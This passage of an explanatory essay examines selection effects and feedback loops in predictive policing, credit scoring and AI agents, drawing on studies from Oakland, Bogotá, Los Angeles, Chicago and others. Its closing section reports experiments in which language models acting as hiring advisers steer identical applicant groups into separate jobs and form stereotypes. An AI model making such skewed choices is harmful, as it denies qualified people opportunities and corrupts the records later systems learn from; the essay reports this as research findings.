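Lum and Isaac then had the algorithm forecast drug crime for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was about the same in all these groups. The algorithm had no data on race, but the locations of past arrests were enough to reproduce the disparity. Lum and Isaac also ran a simulation in which officers found 20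 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the forecasts became increasingly concentrated on the same squares.

The survey estimates have weaknesses. They apply national patterns to one city, miss drug use that people hide from interviewers, and place all drug use at people's homes. Lum answered critics on the last point in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. Research suggests that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings, and about 65 per cent of the Oakland incidents were for possession. Some of the rest probably involved dealing, which could be concentrated on a few streets, and a survey of drug users would not detect that. Still, the estimates of drug use would have to be extremely wrong to account for a 200-fold difference in arrests.

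The comparison cannot separate the effect of patrols from the effect of residents' calls. Lum also explains that the data included both arrests and drug incidents that the police had recorded without arresting anyone.

### Crimes that victims report

PredPol replied that its product did not work this way. Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes the company's explanation that it avoided drug crimes because police can choose to enforce drug laws more in some neighbourhoods than in others. PredPol's customers wanted forecasts of crimes like burglary and car theft, which the police usually learn about from victims. Brantingham and colleagues add that if such data created a feedback loop, it would send officers to places where residents were asking for help.

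Lum answered that this defence works only if reported crimes are representative of all crimes. The household survey shows that they are not representative by crime type, since victims report car thefts far more often than other thefts. But PredPol ranked places, so its forecasts would be distorted only if reporting also varied between neighbourhoods. There are no published reporting rates from the US survey for parts of a city.

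Bogotá's chamber of commerce regularly asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, between 5 and 18 per cent of residents in each of the city's 19 urban districts had been victims, and between 13 and 33 per cent of those victims had reported the crime. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, used these figures to simulate six years of crime in the city. They generated crimes with a model similar to PredPol's and adjusted the number in each district to match the survey. They then deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district matched its surveyed reporting rate.

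The researchers trained one model on all the simulated crimes and an identical one on only the reported crimes. Each day for 189 days, both models picked as hot spots the 50 squares, one kilometre on each side, with the highest forecasts. The researchers repeated this with 50 different sets of simulated crimes. The model trained on all crimes picked about the right number of hot spots in every district, but the one trained on reports picked only 20 per cent of the right number in Usaquén and 126 per cent in Kennedy.

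Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate in the city and the lowest reporting rate. Of every 1,000 residents there, 180 had been victims and about 23 of them had told the police. Kennedy had only 130 victims per 1,000 residents, but about 36 of them had told the police.

The table shows how much true crime a square needed, on average, before the model trained on reports picked it. The figures are low because the researchers scaled down the city's population to save computing time.

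| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported | Lowest true crime rate of a chosen square (crimes per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |

When the model was trained on all crimes, the threshold was about 0.5 in every district that regularly had hot spots. When it was trained only on reported crimes, a square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be predicted as a hot spot. A simple moving average of past reports gave similar results, so the distortion does not depend on PredPol's formula.

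Akpinar and colleagues also tried dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the model often picked the wrong squares within a district because low reporting leaves few records. Suppose ten crimes happen in a square and victims report 13 per cent of crimes. The police have a one in four chance of hearing of none of them, and dividing zero by 0.13 still gives zero. If they hear of three, the corrected figure is 23.

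The simulation included no police, and its model had the correct formula because the same one had generated the data. It shows that a forecast based on victims' reports can still be wrong when reporting varies as much as it did in Bogotá, but it does not measure the error in any real deployment. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulated Baltimore, could not have found this effect because it gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate.

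In the United States, it is hard to guess which neighbourhoods would gain or lose patrols if police relied on forecasts based on victims' reports. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites a 2012 federal report that found Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely than others to call the police. If that holds within a city, these forecasts would overestimate crime in the neighbourhoods where those victims live. But Akpinar and colleagues cite research that found no consistent link between a neighbourhood's poverty and whether victims report crimes.

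### What the Los Angeles experiment compared

The strongest evidence in PredPol's favour comes from a randomised trial that its founders ran with the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported the effects on crime of this trial and a similar one in Kent, England. Brantingham and colleagues later used the Los Angeles data to study arrests.

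The trial took place in three police divisions. Every day, the algorithm and a crime analyst each mapped twenty squares at high risk of burglary, car theft or theft from cars. Officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing who or what had made it. At average levels of patrol, reported crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 per cent with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

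The arrests were as follows, added up over the three divisions and adjusted for an unequal number of days in one of them.

| People arrested | Days with analyst's map | Days with algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2,245 (41%) | 2,164 (41%) |
| Latino | 2,470 (45%) | 2,447 (46%) |
| White | 755 (14%) | 714 (13%) |

The proportions hardly differ, and a statistical test found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.70). However, the comparison covers all arrests in the three divisions, and only about 6 per cent of those on the algorithm's days were inside the squares on its map. The maps were unlikely to affect the rest.

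Police made 326 arrests inside the squares on the algorithm's days, nearly double the 169 on the analysts' days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the difference to the algorithm's better forecasts, since its squares also contained about twice as many reported crimes. The racial mix of those arrested again did not differ significantly, but the numbers are small. In Southwest division, where most of these arrests took place, 70 per cent of those arrested were Black with the analysts' maps and 76 per cent with the algorithm's. The margin of error on that difference is about 11 percentage points either way, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect.

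The choice of comparison limits the result more than the sample size does. The analysts worked for the same police force and could use the same crime reports as the software. If those reports exaggerated crime in some neighbourhoods, both maps would have sent officers there, and the trial would have found no difference. It was designed to test whether the software was worse than the analysts and could not show whether either sent officers to the right places. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether the arrests themselves were biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

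Jabri's working paper comes closer to measuring the effect of sending officers to a square. In November 2019, a police department serving more than a million people added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used for its daytime map. The software kept calculating the old map but no longer sent it to officers. Jabri could therefore compare squares on the old map before the change, when officers saw it, with squares on it afterward, when they did not.

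When officers were given a square, serious property and violent crime there fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, compared with an average of 9.3. Jabri found no sign that the crime had moved to neighbouring squares. When the analysis included those squares, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, but arrests of Black people did not. Jabri found weaker evidence that traffic arrests of Black people rose. These findings are consistent with the Los Angeles result, because patrolling a square can increase racial disparities whether an algorithm or an analyst chose it.

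Jabri also found that reports of gunfire rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 squares, roughly as much as the average in PredPol squares. More patrols are unlikely to have caused more gunfire. Jabri suggests that officers heard shots and called them in, or that residents were more willing to call with police nearby. The department's forecasts used calls about gunfire as one input, so even a system that avoids arrest data can learn from records that depend on where officers have been.

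### Scoring forecasts against reported crime

The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, showed that PredPol's forecasts in 38 places fell disproportionately on poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. It could not check the forecasts' accuracy at the time, because an officer who visits a square may prevent the crime that the software predicted there. To account for this, a researcher needs to know which squares officers visited.

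The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes a test using information from Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. From late February to mid-December 2018, the software made 23,760 predictions for the city, each naming a square, a shift and a type of crime. The journalists removed the 129 predictions where an officer had visited the square and compared the rest with crimes reported to the police. They counted a prediction as correct if someone reported that type of crime in that square during that shift. Fewer than 100 predictions, or less than 0.5 per cent, were correct. The rate was 0.6 per cent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 per cent for burglaries.

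These percentages make the software look worse than it was. It made 80 predictions a day, but residents reported only 336 crimes of the relevant types over the whole period, just over one a day. Even if each crime had matched exactly one prediction, only 1.4 per cent of predictions would have been correct. A fairer measure is the share of reported crimes that the software predicted, which was 34 out of 336, or 10 per cent. The Markup considered this slightly better than picking places at random.

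Unreported crime cannot explain such a poor result. If victims reported only a quarter of burglaries, both inside and outside the predicted squares, counting every burglary would raise the success rate from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. The share of burglaries predicted would not change, because the successes and the total would increase by the same factor.

If reporting varies between neighbourhoods, however, this kind of test favours the software. The example districts, A and B, have the same number of thefts, but victims in District B report twice as many. The software's theft predictions will therefore succeed twice as often in District B, and a version that sent every patrol there would score better than one that divided them equally. Unreported crimes in District A are missing from both the training data and the test, so even a high score would not have shown that the software could predict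 where crime occurred. The Markup states that its investigation relied on reported crime, as the software did.

The Plainfield results are evidence of weak prediction, but they show little about selection. They also can't show what happens when police act on the forecasts, because officials said Plainfield's police had not used the software to direct patrols and the 129 visits were coincidences. The city paid $20,500 for the first year and later dropped the product.

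### Chicago's scores for people

The first version of Chicago's list predicted who would be murdered. Its two inputs were counts of a person's links to homicide victims through shared arrests. A person had a first-degree link if someone arrested with them later became a homicide victim, and a second-degree link if someone arrested with them had a first-degree link. The model counted these links over five years and gave more weight to recent ones. Its designers, at the Illinois Institute of Technology, drew on research showing that people who know murder victims are more likely to be murdered.

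In March 2013, the Chicago police used these scores to draw up a list of 426 people, mostly the highest scorers in each district. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, compared people on the list with others who had similar scores and arrest histories but were not on it. Over the following year, those on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or murdered, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Murders in the city fell after the list came out, but they had already been falling, and tests with false start dates showed the same drop.

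The extra arrests are hard to interpret. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. The way people were selected may also have contributed, because police headquarters reviewed the model's scores and used its own intelligence to decide whom to include. If it chose people whom officers already suspected of violence, they might have been arrested more often even without the list. The researchers could match people only on recorded information, and they say their method reduces this bias without removing it.

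The plan was to prevent violence, but district commanders received little guidance on how. Most told their officers to contact people on the list, either by visiting them or when they saw them on the street. Lum and Isaac describe one such visit, in which a police commander warned Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, not to commit further crimes. At more than two thirds of the 48 management presentations that the RAND team observed, nobody mentioned the list. Hollywood, one of the evaluators, blamed poor implementation more than the idea of prediction, according to Fortune (2016).

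The model probably found people at unusually high risk of being murdered, but its list was too short to include most future victims. It contained only 426 people in a city of 2.7 million. Only 3 of the 405 people murdered in the year after March 2013 were on the list, as one of the evaluators wrote in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Those 3 were less than 1 per cent of the victims, but they represent a murder rate among listed people about 47 times the city average. This estimate is rough because it rests on three deaths.

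A longer list would still have missed some victims because the model relied on arrest data. Saunders and colleagues found that 21 per cent of the murder victims had no criminal history, so a model that scored only people with arrests could not have identified them. Just 16 per cent had a recorded association with an earlier homicide victim, the only kind of information the first model used. Some of the others may have had friends who had been murdered, but arrest records show a friendship only if the police arrested both friends together.

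Later versions of the Chicago police's risk model predicted whether a person would be the victim or the offender in a shooting within the next 18 months, based on their age, arrests for violence and weapons offences, and history as a victim of shootings or assaults. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) explains that the police scored everyone they had arrested in the previous four years, even if the arrest was for speeding, which came to 399,412 people by July 2018. They did not score victims they had never arrested, even those with gunshot wounds, because only arrested people had an identification number in the database.

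The Inspector General also criticised the models for treating an arrest as evidence of guilt, even when a court had acquitted the person or prosecutors had dropped the case. Other faults were unrelated to selection. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and some records showed people committing crimes after they had died. All Chicago police staff could see the scores, and many misunderstood them. One district commander thought that about 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but 16 per cent were confirmed gang members in the police's own data.

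Using the scores could also have made them look more accurate than they were. The police usually identify the offender in a shooting by arresting someone. If a high score makes officers more likely to suspect and arrest a person, as the RAND results suggest it might, some of those arrests will count as correct predictions.

### Where these systems stand in late 2026

The best-known products have closed. Chicago shut down its models on 1 November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop them. Geolitica planned to cease operations at the end of 2023. The Markup reported that SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers but did not buy its crime prediction code. SoundThinking already owned HunchLab, a rival forecasting product it bought in 2018. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing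 Part 6*, from July 2026, still treats predictive policing as one of the main and most disputed strategies in American policing.

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not apply to systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. It would not have covered PredPol, which scored places, and it probably would not have covered Chicago's first model, which predicted future victims rather than offenders.

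The US federal government has moved towards making predictions about drivers. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the Border Patrol was using licence plate cameras and an algorithm to find cars with suspicious travel patterns, and that local police then stopped some of the drivers. In September 2026, 404 Media reported that Border Patrol units were also analysing Americans' financial activity and passing the results to local police. According to the extract on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page, the police then stopped drivers who were not suspected of any specific crime. Such stops produce selective labels, because officers find out what a car contains only if they search it.

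Some researchers now use similar methods to examine the records themselves. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (November 2026) groups areas with similar patterns of recorded crime and looks for any whose reporting differs from the rest of their group. The difference might reflect a reporting problem or an unusual amount of crime, and according to the paper, it is not an estimate of missing crime.

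## What happens when a model's decisions shape its next data

In Lum and Isaac's simulation of patrols in Oakland, officers found extra crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and the next forecasts sent them back more often. In a feedback loop like this one, a model's output changes which data people collect, and those data change the next model. The loop can correct an early mistake, preserve it or make it worse. Which of these happens depends largely on whether any data still arrive from the places and people the model passed over.

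### Patrols drawn from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds one ball for each crime on file, red for A and black for B. Every morning someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. Each district therefore receives patrols in proportion to its past discoveries.

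The model assumes, in the police's favor, that an officer who visits a district discovers crime at that district's true rate. The aim is for each district's share of the patrols to match its share of the crime.

Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate, the officer finds a crime on half of all visits, and the urn starts with two balls of each colour. The first five days might go like this:

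| Day | Balls for A and B | Chance of patrolling B | District patrolled | Crime found | Balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 2 | 50% | B | Yes | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 60% | B | No | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 60% | B | Yes | 2 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | 67% | A | No | 2 and 4 |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | 67% | B | Yes | 2 and 5 |

By day 6, luck alone has raised the chance of patrolling B to 71 per cent, and the rules do nothing to return it to 50. The urn holds two red balls and five black ones, so on average five sevenths of the next discoveries will be in B, which keeps the expected mix the same. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the mix less, and the proportions settle. If the officer had instead chosen by coin toss each morning, the discoveries would have approached an even split.

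The share of patrols in A settles at a random value. This value follows a beta distribution, whose density at x is proportional to x^(a−1) (1 − x)^(b−1), where a and b are the numbers of balls for A and B in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with two balls of each colour, there is a 31 per cent chance that one district's share settles above three quarters.

Starting with a larger file removes most of the randomness in the long-run split of patrols but preserves any distortion already in the records. The two example districts from earlier have the same number of thefts, but A has 200 records and B has 400. If the urn starts with those records, B's long-run share of patrols has a 95 per cent chance of falling between 63 and 70 per cent. New discoveries would not correct the file, even if officers kept finding thefts at the same rate in both districts forever.

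### When one district has slightly more crime

Ensign and colleagues also considered a crime rate of 10 per cent per visit in A and 11 per cent in B. B should then receive about 52 per cent of the patrols, but in the urn model it eventually receives all of them.

To see why, let x be the share of balls that belong to B. On any day the urn gains a ball for B with probability 0.11x and a ball for A with probability 0.10(1 − x), so B's share of the new balls is

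0.11x / [0.11x + 0.10(1 − x)].

B's share of the new balls is larger than its current share, x, for any mix of the two colours. Even when B has exactly the 52.4 per cent of balls it should have, it contributes 54.8 per cent of the new ones, because its higher crime rate raises both the number of visits and the discoveries per visit.

The result describes the infinite long run, and getting close to it can take a very long time. If chance is averaged out, B's count grows by a factor of 2.14 each time A's count doubles. For B's share to rise from 50 to 90 per cent, A's count would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Over any period that matters to a police force, a difference between 10 and 11 per cent would do less damage than the luck of the first few draws or a distorted starting file.

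Patrols concentrate in one area faster when the difference between areas is larger and when older data is dropped sooner. Ensign and colleagues used Lum and Isaac's data for the two parts of Oakland with the most drug records (609 and 379). Based on estimated drug use, the busier area had 56.7 per cent of the pair's crime. In their simulation, each ball in the urn had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day, to imitate software that trains only on recent data. This kept the number of balls small, so each new discovery had more effect on where patrols went. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly every patrol was going to the busier area.

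### What residents' reports change

Residents can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby, so their reports provide data from the district the officer did not visit. Ensign and colleagues added these reports to the urn and derived its long-run mix. For crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, their equations give the following results.

| Weight given to residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in B |
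|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports weaken the loop but remove it only if the police ignore their own discoveries. They are correct, but the table also shows that little of the error remains once reports have substantial weight. In the Oakland example, giving reports and discoveries equal weight would put the busier area's share at about 60 per cent, compared with the correct 56.7.

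These figures assume that residents of both districts report the same fraction of crimes. If the fractions differ, an urn filled only with reports still has no feedback loop, but it keeps the selection effect in the reports, as the simulated forecasts for Bogotá did.

### Discounting discoveries by the chance of a visit

The loop arises because the police find more crime where they spend more time, and the urn model counts the extra discoveries as extra crime. Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding each discovery with a probability equal to the chance that the officer would be in that district.

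Suppose the urn sends the officer to B on 90 per cent of days, and a visit to either district uncovers a crime 10 per cent of the time. In 1,000 days the officer will discover about 90 crimes in B and 10 in A. Discarding 90 per cent of B's discoveries leaves 9, and discarding 10 per cent of A's also leaves 9. The remaining records correctly show equal crime in the two districts.

In the urn, the rule is to draw a second ball after each discovery and add the new ball only if the second ball has the other colour. With A's share of the balls written as y, the chances of adding a ball are

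for A: y × (crime rate in A) × (1 − y)

for B: (1 − y) × (crime rate in B) × y.

Both contain the factor y(1 − y), so new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates, whatever the urn currently holds. Dividing each area's discoveries by its chance of a visit would have the same effect without discarding data. For example, 90 discoveries divided by 0.9 and 10 divided by 0.1 both give 100. This applies the rule that a record made with probability e stands for 1/e events. When the data also include residents' reports, the discount applies only to the officers' discoveries.

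With the correction, the simulated Oakland urns moved to the right proportions. Ensign and colleagues then tested it on PredPol's published algorithm, retraining the algorithm each day on the previous 180 days of data and repeating a simulated year 300 times. Without the correction, the share of patrols in each area varied wildly between runs. With it, the share still fluctuated a lot, but around the correct value. A police force could apply the correction to the input data without access to the software's code.

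Reweighting the discoveries requires knowing each area's chance of a visit, and that chance must be above zero everywhere. The simulation chose an area at random each day, with odds set by the forecast, but the real PredPol maps listed only the squares with the highest forecasts. If a square never appears on the map and officers never visit it for other reasons, it produces no discoveries to reweight.

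The correction also accounts only for where officers go. If officers record 40 per cent of the crimes they come across in B and 20 per cent of those in A, the corrected urn will end up with twice as many patrols in B as in A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if discoveries do not follow the true crime rates.

### Three forecasting methods in Baltimore

An urn model with two districts and fixed crime rates is much simpler than a real city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* used 207,447 real crime records from Baltimore to test how such loops behave. It compared PredPol's formula with an older approach, hot spots policing, in which a program places a small smooth bump on the map for each past crime and adds up the bumps. One version of the hot spots method used a month of past crimes, and the other used at least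 a year.

The simulation covered 300 days from 1 January 2019. Each day, a method distributed officers among neighbourhoods. Each officer had a 50 per cent chance of detecting any given crime in their neighbourhood, so one officer would detect half the crimes and three would detect 87.5 per cent. The detected crimes went into the data for the next day. Eight settings varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all types or aggravated assault only) and whether residents also reported 40 per cent of crimes. The researchers ran each setting 20 times.

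The table shows the number of settings in which each kind of inequality grew during the simulation. The racial gaps are between mostly Black and mostly White neighbourhoods.

| Inequality that grew | PredPol | Hot spots, one month | Hot spots, a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of officers across neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Racial gap in officers relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
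| Racial gap in average share of officers | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

A feedback loop does not always run away, at least not within 300 days. The hot spots method with the longer memory usually did not concentrate officers any further. This fits the urn model, where a large stock of old balls limits the effect of each new one. Some racial gaps shrank because patrols that had initially favoured neighbourhoods of one race were shifting towards those of the other. These gaps could have widened again in the opposite direction if the simulation had continued.

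PredPol moved officers towards Black neighbourhoods when it used data on aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used data on all crimes. The second result is the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found with drug crime in Oakland.

PredPol's inequalities grew in more settings than those of the other methods, but it started from a better position. Averaged over the 300 days, it had the smallest racial gap relative to crime in six of the eight settings and detected the most crimes in seven. By the last day, the long-memory hot spots method was detecting the most crimes in six settings.

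Not all of these trends come from feedback. The simulation used real crimes, whose locations changed with the seasons and with events in the city. The researchers stopped at 300 days partly because longer runs would have made it harder to separate these changes from the effects of feedback. They describe an earlier experiment, from 2022, in which Chapman and colleagues isolated the feedback better by scattering artificial crimes at random and letting PredPol's formula direct patrols. Clear hot spots formed within 48 days, and none appeared when the feedback was removed.

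Patrols in the Baltimore simulation also never prevented a crime. Jabri's study of real patrols found that they reduced serious crime. This would leave officers with less crime to discover in the places they visit most, which would weaken the feedback loop.

### A lender that sees only its own borrowers

In these simulations, patrols affect what the police see but not what people do. A lender's model can change both what the lender sees and what borrowers do. Someone who gets a loan and repays it has a better credit history the next year, and someone who defaults has a worse one. Researchers call it *performative prediction* when using a model changes the population it makes predictions about.

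Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2020, studied what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on the population that the previous version produced. They proved that if the population does not react too strongly, the models converge to a *stable* model, meaning one that has the lowest loss of any model on the population it produces. But the proof assumes that the developer sees everyone's outcome, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

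*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a small example to show how much difference this makes. Ninety per cent of applicants have the feature x = −1, ten per cent have x = 1, and all of them would repay. The model has a single parameter θ, which can range from 0 to a maximum B. It gives each applicant the score θx, converts the score to a probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), and accepts anyone whose score is at least zero.

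If the lender could see everyone's outcome, the average log loss would be

0.9 ln(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^(−θ)).

This is lowest at θ = 0, where the model predicts that everyone has a 50 per cent chance of repaying and accepts them all. Fifty per cent is far too low, but the model is too simple to improve its predictions for one group without worsening them for the other, and the first group is much larger.

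If the lender starts with any θ above zero, it accepts only the applicants with x = 1 and sees that all of them repay. The loss on these applicants is ln(1 + e^(−θ)), which keeps falling as θ grows, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum. If B is 5, the model now gives the rejected applicants, who make up 90 per cent of the total, a less than 1 per cent chance of repaying, when in fact they would all repay. This is the worst possible model, with an average loss of 4.5 on the whole population compared with 0.69 for the best model, but its average loss on the applicants in the lender's own records is only 0.007.

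The applicants in this example do not react to the model, so selective labels are enough to cause the failure. Whether the lender fails also depends on where it starts. A lender that began with θ = 0 would accept everyone, see every outcome and stay at the right answer.

### Using a range for the rejected applicants

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy uses the features of rejected applicants, which the lender does know. For each rejected applicant, it takes a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the chance of repayment. The model then trains on the real outcomes of accepted applicants and on a pessimistic loss for rejected ones. This loss is at least as large as the expected loss for any chance of repayment between l and u.

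The method can be applied to the tiny example even if the lender knows nothing about the rejected group, so that l = 0 and u = 1. The total loss becomes

ln(1 + e^(−θ)) + 0.9 ln(1 + e^θ),

which is lowest at θ = ln(10/9), or about 0.105. That is close to the correct value of 0, whereas ordinary retraining ends at B. The model now gives the large group a 47 per cent chance of repaying. This is still just below the cut-off, so the lender goes on rejecting them and never finds out that they would all have repaid. The remedy stops the model from becoming confident about people it has not observed, but it does not collect their outcomes.

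To narrow the range, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that similar people have similar chances of repayment. They let the chance differ by at most L for each unit of distance between two applicants' features. If an accepted applicant has chance α, a rejected applicant at distance d then has a chance between α − Ld and α + Ld. With L = 0.15 and α = 60 per cent, the rejected applicant's chance is between 45 and 75 per cent at distance 1. At distance 4 it could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, so the comparison gives no information.

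They proved that the method stays within a bounded distance of the stable model, but could not prove that it converges. The bound is tighter when the lender rejects fewer people and when the limits are closer together.

They then simulated a lender retraining its model 400 times, with 100,000 applicants in each round and starting data based on real US credit scores. For rejected applicants, the average gap between the limits shrank to about 8 percentage points. The method's loss was close to that of a model trained on every applicant's outcome, and the method came closer to the stable model than any alternative did. One alternative, which reused data from earlier rounds, did no better than training on the latest accepted applicants alone, because the old data had gaps in the same places.

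The simulated lender knew the correct value of L. Overstating or understating L by half hardly changed the loss, but a value that is too small can produce limits that exclude the truth. A lender with a fixed cut-off cannot determine L from its accepted applicants, because those applicants provide no evidence about how fast repayment changes below the cut-off. In another experiment, the researchers estimated L from a small group of applicants the lender had accepted at random.

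### Language models as hiring managers

A language-model agent can create a selection effect without any historical records. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring game that psychologists designed for people. The study builds on *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022), which examined how people come to see differences between groups that do not differ.

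The player advises the mayor of an invented city whose residents belong to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and four applicants, one from each group. The player recommends an applicant, learns whether that person succeeded and earns a point if so. It never learns how the other three would have done. The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant has a 90 per cent chance of success in every job, but the player does not know this.

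Wu and colleagues measured how much each player confined groups to particular job classes. Their stratification index is 2 minus the average entropy, in bits, of each group's distribution over the four classes. It is 0 if every group is spread evenly, 1 if each group is split equally between two classes, and 2 if each group does only one kind of job. Random choices score above 0 because 40 hires are too few to spread every group exactly evenly.

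| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before it answers | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The leading models' average is about 65 per cent above the human score. Tech Brew reported the same gap when the study appeared at a conference in July 2026.

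Within each family, newer and larger models separated the groups more. Claude Sonnet 4's score was over eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Models that did better on a standard test of social bias, which asks isolated questions about real groups, tended to do worse in the game. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw more precise conclusions from past results, including results due only to luck. All the models they tested are now old, so the trend may not hold for models from late 2026.

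These stereotypes formed during the game. When Wu and colleagues gave the models a single vacancy with no earlier results, their choices were less stratified than random play over 40 rounds. In the full game, the groups assigned to each job usually varied between runs of the same model. When the researchers replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and chose jobs that people stereotypically associate with each, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash made much the same assignments in every run. In that version, the segregation came mostly from associations the models had already learned.

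Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, found a similar effect in groups of agents that worked and talked together. Every agent had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at every task, but the agents still came to see one another as suited to particular roles. Their average score on an index of role stereotyping was about 0.7 when tasks were assigned at random and about 0.9 when another language model assigned them based on past performance. Since stereotypes also formed under random assignment, the assigning model's choices can account only for the increase.

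### Does ignoring identical options cost anything?

One objection to the hiring game is that the agent followed its instructions to make good hires and had no reason to keep experimenting when nine hires in ten succeeded. All the applicants are equally good, so an agent that hires only Tufa doctors can expect 36 successes in 40 rounds, as many as an agent that treats everyone alike.

Wu and colleagues partly addressed this by lowering every applicant's chance of success to 10 per cent. Most hires then failed, so an agent that did not know the groups were equal had good reason to try another. Stratification fell, sometimes by a lot. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 when it reasoned before answering, but still 1.23 when it answered directly. Only two combinations of model and prompt, GPT-4o answering directly and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning first, scored below random choice. The high success rate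 was therefore only part of the cause. With more realistic success rates, ranging from 6 to 87 per cent by job, GPT-4o's scores rose again to 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it.

The groups were still identical in those runs, so sticking with one of them did not lower the agent's chance of success. In another version of the game it did, because each group was best at one class of job. A group had a 90 per cent chance of success in its best class and chances of 85, 80 and 75 per cent in the others. After 40 rounds, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was most likely to succeed in each class. The models named the best group 26.3 per cent of the time and the worst 23.3 per cent, while random guessing would name each 25 per cent of the time. After 80 rounds, they named the best group 26.2 per cent of the time.

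The differences were small and hard to detect in so few rounds. An agent that divided its 80 hires evenly would have only five results for each group in each class, and if it then chose the group with the most successes, it would be right about 39 per cent of the time. The models were right much less often, and doubling the number of rounds did not help them, because their own choices had limited what they could learn.

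The objection is also based only on the agent's points. A Weki applicant who would have made a good doctor doesn't get the job, and the city's files come to hold records of many successful Tufa doctors and hardly any successful Weki ones. If a later model were trained on those files, its data would not show that nobody had given the Weki a chance.

### Exploration as a source of data

An agent *explores* when it chooses an option partly to learn about it, even if another option currently looks better. In the hiring game, exploration is the agent's only source of data about groups it has not been hiring.

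Making a model's output more random is a poor substitute for having it try the options it knows least about. Wu and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words less predictable, and found no significant reduction in stratification for three of the four models. The fourth, Qwen 2.5 72B, still scored 0.91. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports a similar result for repeated choices between two options with unknown chances of reward. More randomness changed how the behaviour looked, but the models still learned slowly and stuck rigidly to their preferences.

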